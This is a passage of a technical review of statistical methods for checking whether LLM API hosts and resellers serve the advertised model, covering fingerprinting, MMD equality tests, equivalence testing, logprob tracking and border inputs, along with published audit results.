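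They ran LLMmap on eight models at each service, after expanding its list of known models from 42 to 60. In this table, "match" means that the closest known model was the advertised one. "Distant" means that the answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the stored fingerprint as the official endpoint's answers were.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | match | Qwen2.5-7B |
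| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | match |
| GPT-5 mini | match, distant | match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | match, distant | match | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | match | match | match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | match, distant | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed, and three more (12.50%) were distant. Not all the failures look like fraud. A reseller has no obvious reason to serve GPT-5 to customers who ordered the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so the fingerprint may have failed to distinguish two closely related models.

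Zhang and colleagues also ran Gao and colleagues' equality test, which checks whether two endpoints give the same distribution of answers. The test detected a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons across four sets of questions: 19 of 22 at service A, 7 at E and 14 at H.

Three services matched the Gemini 2.5 Flash fingerprint but performed far worse than the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they averaged 36.95%, compared with 83.82% for the official model. On a set of legal questions, they were 40 to 43 points behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. This is a guess, and other settings could be responsible. The three services' MedQA scores were within a point of one another, which makes a shared technical cause more likely than three separate model substitutions.

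Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched its fingerprint but scored 40 points below the official endpoint on the AIME mathematics competition. The equality test found no difference on questions from the same competition, so a customer relying on either test would have missed the gap.

### When the model is not on the list

LLMmap always picks the nearest of the 60 models on its list, even when the model that is answering isn't among them. It matched some endpoints offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues point out that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests. Still, it seems more likely that the services ran a model that wasn't on the list, or GPT-5 itself with unusual prompts or settings. Their answers were also far from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint, at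 distances of 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own.

Service H's DeepSeek-Chat is a similar case. Its nearest match was Gemma 2 9B, at a distance of 23.4. But the service's model and the official DeepSeek-Chat were either both right or both wrong on 94% of the MedQA questions, and the service's model got 72% correct overall, compared with 73% for the official one. A much smaller model from another company would be unlikely to match DeepSeek's results that closely.

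These doubts apply more to the identities of the substitutes than to the finding that the endpoints were unusual. An endpoint whose answers resemble another model's more than the advertised one's has behaved differently from the reference, whatever the cause. But honest endpoints can also fail this way, and estimates of how often this happens conflict. In a controlled test with three honest endpoints and three false ones, Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% for LLMmap. Fang and colleagues got 5 false alarms from 16 honest endpoints, or 31%. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail.

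Zhang and colleagues trained LLMmap on their enlarged list of models, while Fang and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method, added new models to the existing version without retraining. However, all the substitutes in the controlled test were on Zhang and colleagues' list, so the test provides little evidence about unlisted models.

One remedy is to include "none of these" as a possible test result. Pasquini and colleagues built an open-set version of LLMmap that stores each model's fingerprint in a database, so that users can add a model without retraining. It was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on and 81% for models added later. An extra classifier for detecting whether a model was in the database was about 82% accurate. An error rate of nearly one in five is a serious weakness when there are so many models and new ones appear every week.

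Verification does not need a list of known models. KBF needs a record of only the named model, and it flags an unknown substitute as readily as a well-known one. But the auditor learns only that the endpoint's output does not match the record, not which model produced it.

### Robustness and sensitivity

A good fingerprint has to identify the model under different system prompts and temperatures, because hosts and app makers often change these. This tolerance makes it likely to miss small edits to the model. If legitimate changes of settings regularly alter ten answers, ten altered answers can't count as a sign of tampering.

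In the Sonnet example, suppose a host edits the model and ten answers that used to match the record no longer do. With the usual 3 mismatches, the total is 13, which is below KBF's threshold of 16, so KBF doesn't flag the endpoint. A paired test, the question-by-question comparison that Kübler and colleagues use, would find ten changes away from the record and none towards it. A split that uneven would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time, so the paired test would flag the edit. It would also flag a harmless new system prompt that changed the same ten answers.

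Fang and colleagues tested nine endpoints serving GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2, mostly quantized to 8 or 4 bits, against full-precision references. KBF flagged none of them, but a paired test on the same answers distinguished four from their references. Fang and colleagues count the lack of flags as a success because the endpoints were serving the named model, though a customer who had paid for full precision might call it a failure.

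The equality test was run on five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. It caught all 60 swaps but also flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints. KBF caught all 60 and flagged none of the honest ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the equality test, because a new system prompt or temperature does change the distribution of answers, which is what that test detects. Its alarms on honest endpoints are false only if the tester wants to know which model is answering.

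Fingerprints based on random choices are similarly sensitive. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by how often they give each possible one-word answer to a simple prompt. Fang and colleagues report that, for 10 of its 34 pairs of endpoints serving the same model at different hosts, the fingerprints were further apart than those of some pairs of different models. These fingerprints reflect the inference engine and the precision as well as the weights.

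A tester who keeps the prompts and settings fixed can safely use a lower threshold, because the outputs then vary less for legitimate reasons. This works well for detecting changes but less well for verifying a third-party host's model against a reference, because the host's hidden prompts and software may legitimately differ from those used for the reference.

### The need for a trustworthy reference

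Even a well-designed test goes wrong if its reference fingerprint was collected under different conditions. Most fingerprints come from new conversations, and Tian found that a long conversation changes how a model answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B chose 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. A test based on random numbers, with its threshold set on new conversations, falsely flagged Gemma in every long session and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of them. LLMmap's prompts led to false alarms in 35 to 100% of sessions, depending on the model, and the equality test did so in 55 to 100%. KBF's own rule kept the false alarm rate at 3%.

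Tian sends the same long conversation to the host and to the developer's endpoint at about the same time, then checks whether the host's reply stands out among the developer's replies. This method gave false alarms in 5.6% of sessions on two closed models.

The auditor also has to decide whose copy of the model counts as genuine. For some open-weight models, Fang and colleagues used another host's endpoint as the reference instead of running the published weights, such as Google's for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Groq's for Llama 4 Scout. An endpoint that passes the DeepSeek-V3.2 test is therefore consistent with Google's version, which might differ from DeepSeek's.

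The reference for a closed model has to come from an official endpoint, and many people buy resold access because they can't use one. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer its API in China. These customers would have to rely on a fingerprint that someone else collected, which could be out of date. Anyone who tested an honest GLM-5 reseller in September against the answers from March would have wrongly accused it. In Fang and colleagues' repeated tests, all 16 models still matched their records after seven weeks, but one of the flagship models had drifted by the ninth week.

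An auditor who can reach both the developer's endpoint and the reseller's should test them on the same day. If both sets of answers have changed from the earlier record in the same way, the developer has probably changed the model. If only the reseller's answers have changed, the cause is probably on the reseller's side.

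## Testing whether two endpoints give the same distribution of answers

If an auditor sends the same prompt to the developer's endpoint and a reseller's, the two answers usually differ even if both endpoints run the same model, because sampling is random. Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token answers, so two samples of long answers may have no answer in common.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts this way at several hosts and on their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The hosts' outputs never exactly matched their own. When two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny numerical differences can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. Gao and colleagues also object that this method checks only the model's first choice at each step. Most users sample, so the other probabilities matter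 to them too.

An unchanged endpoint should keep the probability of each possible answer constant. The auditor can't read those probabilities from text, but can collect many answers from each endpoint and test whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing, and it is the equality test used in the audit of shadow APIs.

### The null hypothesis

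Let x be a prompt from the auditor's list and y a possible answer. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the host. The null hypothesis is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x on the list and every answer y

The sample from P can come from published weights or from the endpoint's own earlier answers. Both samples must use the same prompts and decoding settings.

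This hypothesis is strict. If the host is slightly likelier than the reference to give one particular answer to one prompt, it is false.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues' test measures how far apart P and Q are using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is easiest to understand with one prompt and one-token answers.

Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, and the reference returns A 90% of the time and the host returns it 80%. The two distributions are then the points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and the squared distance between them is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

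The auditor can estimate this number by counting how often pairs of answers match. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two host answers with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One answer from each side matches with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Then

0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02

This is the expansion (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. If the two distributions were identical, all three match rates would be equal and the result would be 0.

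For longer answers, the auditor replaces "match or no match" with a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that scores how similar two answers are. For one prompt, the formula becomes

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are independent answers from the reference, q and q′ are independent answers from the host, and E means the average over all possible draws. With several prompts, the auditor compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

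Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, which in the example are "is it A?" and "is it B?". The MMD is the squared distance between the two distributions' average features. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) uses the square root of this quantity and defines it as the maximum difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions of a limited size that the kernel can express.

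With real samples, the auditor averages over the pairs collected, leaving out pairs of an answer with itself because those always match. Suppose ten reference answers contain nine As and one B, and ten host answers contain eight As and two Bs. The match rates are 0.80 within the reference answers, 0.64 within the host answers and 0.74 between the two sets, so the estimated squared distance is about −0.04. A true squared distance can't be negative, and the estimate is negative here because the sampling error is larger than the true value of 0.02.

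### The permutation test

The auditor can use a permutation test to decide how large an MMD estimate must be to count as evidence that P and Q differ. The test repeatedly shuffles the pooled answers between the two sides and recomputes the MMD each time. If P and Q are equal, every way of dividing the pooled answers into two groups is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level even with few answers.

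In the example, the 20 pooled answers include three Bs. These can split only 2–1 or 3–0 between the two sides, so every shuffle is at least as uneven as the original 2–1 split, and the p-value is 1. If the auditor collected more answers in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.07 with 100 per side and about 0.007 with 200 per side.

Gao and colleagues mostly computed their p-values by drawing both samples from the reference 1,000 times and recording how large the MMD became by chance. This requires many reference answers, which anyone running the model can easily generate. When they repeated some experiments with shuffling instead, the power was similar.

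### The Hamming kernel

A kernel that scores only exact matches works well when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, uses one to compare which tools a model chooses. Such a kernel is nearly useless for long texts, because almost no two are identical, so all the match rates are close to zero.

Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token:

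k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The term 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ} is 1 if the tokens at position i agree and 0 otherwise. The software pads shorter answers to full length. If each word is one token, "The capital is Canberra" and "The city is Canberra" agree at three of four positions. The name comes from the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ.

The Hamming kernel compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers AA or BB, each half the time, and another answers AB or BA, each half the time. The two models never give the same answer, but both have A in each position half the time. The Hamming MMD between them is therefore 0, and collecting more answers won't help the auditor tell them apart with this test.

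Comparing answers position by position can also exaggerate small differences. An extra word at the start of an answer shifts every word after it, so "Well, the capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" don't match at any position.

Gao and colleagues accept these flaws because the alternatives did worse with small samples. The exact-match kernel can in principle detect any difference between P and Q. But with 250 answers per side to Wikipedia prompts, it detected quantization or a watermark only 4 to 5% of the time, compared with 79 to 100% for the Hamming kernel. A kernel based on edit distance, which allows for insertions and deletions, was also much weaker than the Hamming kernel.

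### How well the test works in simulations

Gao and colleagues first ran the test on models they had altered themselves. In each of 25 prompts, they asked a model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages. They sampled answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, averaging ten per prompt, or 250 from each side of the comparison. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the models and changes they tried.

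The median hides a wide spread. This table gives the power for some of the models, with the full 32-bit version as the reference:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unchanged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
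| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit version of Gemma 2 9B no more often than the unaltered model. Cai and colleagues also found power below 20% for quantized versions of smaller models.

The test had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, and its power grew only slowly with more answers. Some of the other tests, which count exact matches, reached full power here with enough answers. The two precisions therefore give different distributions of answers, but the Hamming kernel is barely sensitive to the difference.

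Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, and the test had more than 50% power after one pass through them (42 training steps). This was true even when they trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia prompts. An auditor may therefore be able to detect fine-tuning with prompts unrelated to the training data.

To compare models with different tokenizers, Gao and colleagues had to match characters instead of tokens, which lowers the test's power. The test still detected swaps between model families 100% of the time. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. With Llama 3.1 70B as the reference, the test detected the 8B version only 53% of the time, but an 8-bit copy of the 70B model 99% of the time. A customer would probably mind getting the 8B model much more than getting the 8-bit copy, so how often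 the test detects a change is a poor guide to how much the change matters.

Collecting more answers per prompt can recover much of the lost power. When Gao and colleagues raised the average number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50, the character comparison's power to detect 8-bit Llama 3 8B rose from 30% to 96%. They estimate that an audit of this size would still cost less than $5.

Restricting the model to short answers is another way to raise power. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a fixed set of letters, numbers or colours. They store 1,000 reference answers to each of five prompts, collect 50 per prompt from the host, and compare the frequencies with a chi-squared test instead of the MMD. For the four models whose costs they analysed, which include Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than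 99.5% of the time, averaged over 15 possible substitutes and the genuine model. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But these prompts are unlike most people's work, so an auditor who wants to know how a host handles contracts or code would still have to compare long answers.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies serving the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They used the Wikipedia prompts for all four models, and added programming problems and general chat requests for the two 8B models.

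They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both references. A legitimate endpoint matches at least one of them, so this rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level of 1%, but it somewhat reduces the test's power to detect real changes. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required at least half of the repeats to find a difference.

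| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Replicate | 2 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Most of the 11 flags were clear, but two were near the cut-off. Amazon's Llama 3 70B differed from the references in 58% of repeats, and Groq's Llama 3.1 70B did in 59%. These two results are still unlikely to be chance, because the reference weights failed the test at most 6% of the time.

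Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, which had no endpoints flagged. The paper discloses this connection and says the team shared nothing with any of the companies before publication. The data and code are public, so others can check the result.

The audit is more than two years old, so it doesn't show how these companies serve models today. Differences between hosts are still common, though, as Wu and colleagues found for DeepSeek in 2026. As a control, they tested DeepSeek's own endpoint against itself, and it passed.

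### What a flag proves

A flag is strong evidence that the host's answers to the auditor's prompts during the collection period had a different distribution from the reference answers, but it doesn't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues say their test can't distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, tools or other changes in the serving software.

Perplexity's Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.03 from the reference, about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A distance that large could mean a different model or a lower temperature. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers, as they would at a lower temperature. For example, when asked to continue a text about a book, it repeatedly gave the same publisher and year. In simulations, the test detected a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 every time. Gao and colleagues had requested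 a temperature of 1, so Perplexity may have run the right model and ignored the setting.

Fireworks had disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new request resembles an old one. Caching would make repeated answers less varied, and an audit that repeatedly sends the same prompts is especially likely to trigger it. But caching would presumably have affected all four of Fireworks' endpoints, and the test flagged only one.

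A flag also does not prove that the answers are worse. On the programming problems, Fireworks' flagged Llama 3.1 8B scored 68%, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference, while Groq's scored 26% and Perplexity's 6%. The auditor has to read or score the answers to find out whether a difference is harmful.

### The reference, the settings and the prompts

The test is sensitive to any difference, so the auditor has to remove every difference the host did not cause, which takes more care than the statistics.

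Gao and colleagues had to work out which chat template each host used. The standard Llama 3.1 template inserted the current date, but the prompt token counts that hosts reported matched the older Llama 3 template instead. The researchers therefore used the older template for their own copies. Using the standard one would have meant comparing answers to two different prompts.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B in every trial, while their own test flagged it in fewer than a fifth. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

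A difference in hardware can also trigger the test. Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of Nvidia chip, and the MMD test detected a difference in 8 to 14% of trials, although they had set the false-alarm rate at 5%. An auditor whose chips differ from the host's should expect extra false alarms.

Even a reference the auditor runs may be faulty. In the 2024 audit, the 32-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% of the programming problems and the 16-bit copy only 39%, a much larger gap than one would expect from rounding. An endpoint could pass by resembling either copy, so a fault in one would have made the audit easier to pass. Hosts also choose different penalties and default system prompts, and Mei, Tian and colleagues argue in *API-TAIL* (2026) that an audit should allow for many such legitimate configurations.

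Which changes an auditor can detect depends on the prompts. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the test detected an 8-bit model 11% of the time with English Wikipedia prompts, but 100% of the time with French or Spanish ones. An auditor who uses only English prompts could therefore pass a host whose French-speaking customers get noticeably different answers. With a mix of all five languages in the experiment, the detection rate was 79%. Adding more prompts also raised the test's power, as long as the number of answers per prompt stayed the same.

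### Why passing is not proof of equality

When the test finds no difference, the two distributions may be equal, or the auditor may have collected too few answers to tell. For example, under the 2024 audit's rules, an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B would have failed 0% of the time and an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 12%. All four of Together AI's endpoints passed, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization.

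Smaller changes are even harder to detect. On very slight edits to models, Chauvin and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.67 for the MMD test, where 0.5 is chance. A host can also hide a change by applying it to only some requests. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy, the test's power to detect the change fell to roughly the false-alarm rate.

To get positive evidence that two endpoints are alike, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses. Liu and Gandy describe this as equivalence testing, which drug regulators have long used to compare cheaper medicines with established ones. The auditor chooses a margin θ in advance and tests

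H₀: distance between P and Q ≥ θ, against H₁: distance < θ

Here the test starts from the assumption that the endpoints differ, and the auditor needs enough data to reject it.

Suppose again that the reference answers A 90% of the time, and that the auditor wants to rule out a true rate of 80% or less for the host. If the host answers A 18 times out of 20, exactly the reference rate, an ordinary test would find no difference. But a host with a true rate of 80% would give 18 or more As about 21% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out that rate. If the host answers A 180 times out of 200, the corresponding chance is below 0.1%, which is low enough to rule it out.

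Two real deployments are rarely identical, so with enough answers an ordinary equality test will eventually flag almost any honest host. A margin also helps with this problem. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that raises an alarm only if behaviour has shifted by more than a chosen amount. An auditor can also check the test's result after every new batch of answers without increasing the false-alarm rate.

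Choosing the margin is difficult. In Gao and colleagues' data, the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints' programming scores differed, so no single MMD value marks the point at which a customer would start to notice a difference.

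## Detecting very small changes at low cost

An auditor can also compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This doesn't require the model's weights or a list of other models, so it works for closed models as well as open ones, but it reveals only changes made since the first sample.

A host can change a model at any time, so the auditor has to keep testing, and the cost adds up. DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. They wanted a test cheap enough to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints, so they cut the cost by requesting one token at a time.

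### Logprob tracking

Their method, logprob tracking, uses the logprobs that some hosts return with an answer.

1. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, with the logprobs of the likeliest tokens.
2. The auditor repeats the request, usually ten times in the experiments, because logprobs vary slightly even between identical requests.
3. The auditor averages each token's logprob over the ten answers. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the auditor fills in the lowest logprob on that list, since the missing one can't be higher.
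4. Later, the auditor collects a second sample in the same way and calculates the average difference between the two, S.
5. A permutation test shows how often shuffling the 20 answers between the two samples would give an S at least as large.

The formula for S is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average logprobs in the old and new samples, and n is the number of tokens.

Suppose the most likely tokens are "Hello", "Hi" and "It". Their average logprobs are −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in June, and −0.53, −1.14 and −2.99 in July. The differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, so S is 0.06. If logprobs vary by only about 0.01 between identical requests, a shuffle will almost never produce an S that large. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 answers into two groups of ten, and perhaps only the original division and its mirror image would reach 0.06. The p-value would then be 2/184,756,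 or about 0.00001.

In this example, the probability of "Hello" falls only from 60.7% to 58.9%. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 10,000 answers per side to detect such a small shift. With logprobs, the auditor needs far fewer answers because each one includes the probabilities themselves instead of one random draw from them.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models, to find out how small a change the method can detect. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and made 58 variants of each, 290 in all. They trained some variants further, on between 1 and 512 conversations. In others, they deleted between about a thousandth and all of the weights, or added random noise. During the tests, they mixed their prompts with other users' requests to reproduce the numerical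 noise of a busy server.

They compared logprob tracking with Gao and colleagues' equality test and with 100 algebra questions from the MMLU exam. They scored each algebra question separately, so gains on some questions could not offset losses on others.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
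| Equality test | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A test needs ten answers per prompt, so at $0.14 a year the auditor gets a completely new sample every ten hours. Sending all ten requests every hour would cost about $1.42 a year, still less than 1% of what the other methods cost with one answer per prompt.

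The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the averages alone are weak evidence that logprob tracking is more sensitive, but the results for particular changes are clearer. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 on models that had lost about 0.1% of their weights. The algebra questions reached the same AUC only when about 6% of the weights were lost, and the equality test only at 50%. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

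All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. This is probably because LoRA changes a model very little. In the smallest of the five models, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

TinyChange doesn't include quantized models or altered system prompts, which are among the first changes a customer would suspect. Both would normally affect the first token's logprobs, but the benchmark doesn't measure how reliably the method detects them.

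### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints at ten hosts every hour for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million answers.

They could not tell which alarms were real, so they used a much stricter rule than in the benchmark. They compared each run of 24 hourly answers with the next 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1 means that token probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would have missed the shift from June to July in the example above, which had an S of 0.06.

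Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 are duplicates, because the same change appeared on both the free and paid versions of a model.

| Host | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
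| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, though users might expect these to be more stable because anyone can check the published weights. Azure, OpenAI and xAI had three changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, while the other seven hosts had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate.

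No host confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four of the hosts in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. On a small model at Chutes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. The rule will also have missed many changes, including gradual ones. If a host moves its traffic to new servers over several weeks, each day's answers look much like the previous day's, so comparing one day with the next may never raise an alarm.

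### Where logprob tracking fails

The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues reached returned logprobs. Hosts can also make the method more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for customers using OpenRouter, but not for those using OpenAI's own API. At the prices above, that would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still low.

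A one-token test can also miss changes that appear only later in an answer. For example, a host could shorten its answers at busy times by making the end-of-answer token more likely, without affecting the first token. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare. The test can miss faults that appear only in long conversations, too. The bug that made Claude Code drop its earlier reasoning in March 2026 would not have affected a single letter in a new conversation.

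### Border inputs

If a host returns only text, the auditor usually learns very little from one token. At temperature 0, most short prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most likely first token.

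Suppose tokens A and B have exactly the same logit, so each has a probability of 50% at any temperature above 0. The host then changes the model slightly, and A's logit rises by 0.05. By the softmax formula, A's new probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05 / T)):

| Temperature T | A before the change | A after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 62.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99.3% |

At temperature 1, an auditor who knew the original probability was 50% would need about 12,500 answers to detect the change with 80% power. At temperature 0.01, six answers are enough. An unchanged model would give the same token six times in a row 3% of the time, and the changed model would do so 96% of the time.

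A low temperature helps only if the tokens are tied. If A had started with a lead of 1 over B, its probability at temperature 0.01 would have been almost 100% both before and after the change, and the auditor would not have detected the change.

### The phase-transition theorem

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this contrast holds in general. They consider the best possible test for a small change and show that its power depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens, the squared ratio for one answer works out as

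SNR² = p(1 − p) × δ² / T²

Here p is the probability of one of the tokens, and δ is how much the change shifts the difference between the two logits. The number of answers the auditor needs is inversely proportional to SNR².

If the tokens are tied, p stays at one half however low the temperature is, so the formula becomes δ² / 4T², which grows without limit as T approaches 0. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than 1/T² grows, so p(1 − p)/T² approaches 0. The theorem extends this to any number of tokens. As the temperature approaches 0, a small change becomes extremely easy to detect if two or more tokens tie for the lead, and almost impossible to detect otherwise. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition because there is no intermediate case.

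The theorem does not apply to changes that move all the tied logits by the same amount, because the logits then stay tied. Almost no change to a model's weights does that exactly.

Computers round logits, which creates exact ties that should never occur if logits could take any value. In a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. Numerical noise between requests can also reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Border inputs therefore exist in practice, though the two tokens don't always appear equally often as they do in the theory.

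The theory doesn't fully explain what happens on real endpoints. As the temperature falls towards 0, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but at exactly 0 it jumps to a different value. The paper suggests that hosts have special rules for temperature 0. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, doubts that such rules should cause a jump and leaves it unexplained. The method still works at temperature 0, but the evidence for this comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

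### Finding border inputs and checking them

The method has a search stage and a detection stage. In the search stage, the auditor sends many one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time. If one prompt in a hundred is a border input, finding one takes about 400 requests. The auditor looks for five, then sends each 50 more times to record how often each answer appears. The whole search stage cost less than half a cent per endpoint for the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues went on to monitor.

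In the detection stage, the auditor sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the answers with the record. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If the record is evenly split between A and B and the new answers are all A, the distance is 0.5. If they are two As and one B, the distance is about 0.17. The auditor averages the distances over the five prompts.

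Chauvin and colleagues tested the border-input method on variants of nine models, made in the same ways as the variants in TinyChange. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year. The next-best method that used only text, a version of the equality test at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When models were changed by a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input method still had an AUC of 0.87.

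The $2.2 pays for a full test of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for one request, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 hosts. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. They chose inexpensive endpoints, so the figures may not hold for flagship models. An earlier search that included a few flagship models found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic in 4,720 requests, but none for the same model at Amazon Bedrock in almost 15,000.

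The Claude result suggests that border inputs depend on the host's software and hardware as well as on the weights. They carry some information about the model. If a prompt is a border input at one host, its odds of being one at another host are 2.4 times those of other prompts when both hosts serve the same model, and 1.07 times when they serve different models. This association is too weak to identify a model, so the auditor has to make a separate record for each endpoint.

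### False alarms from three answers

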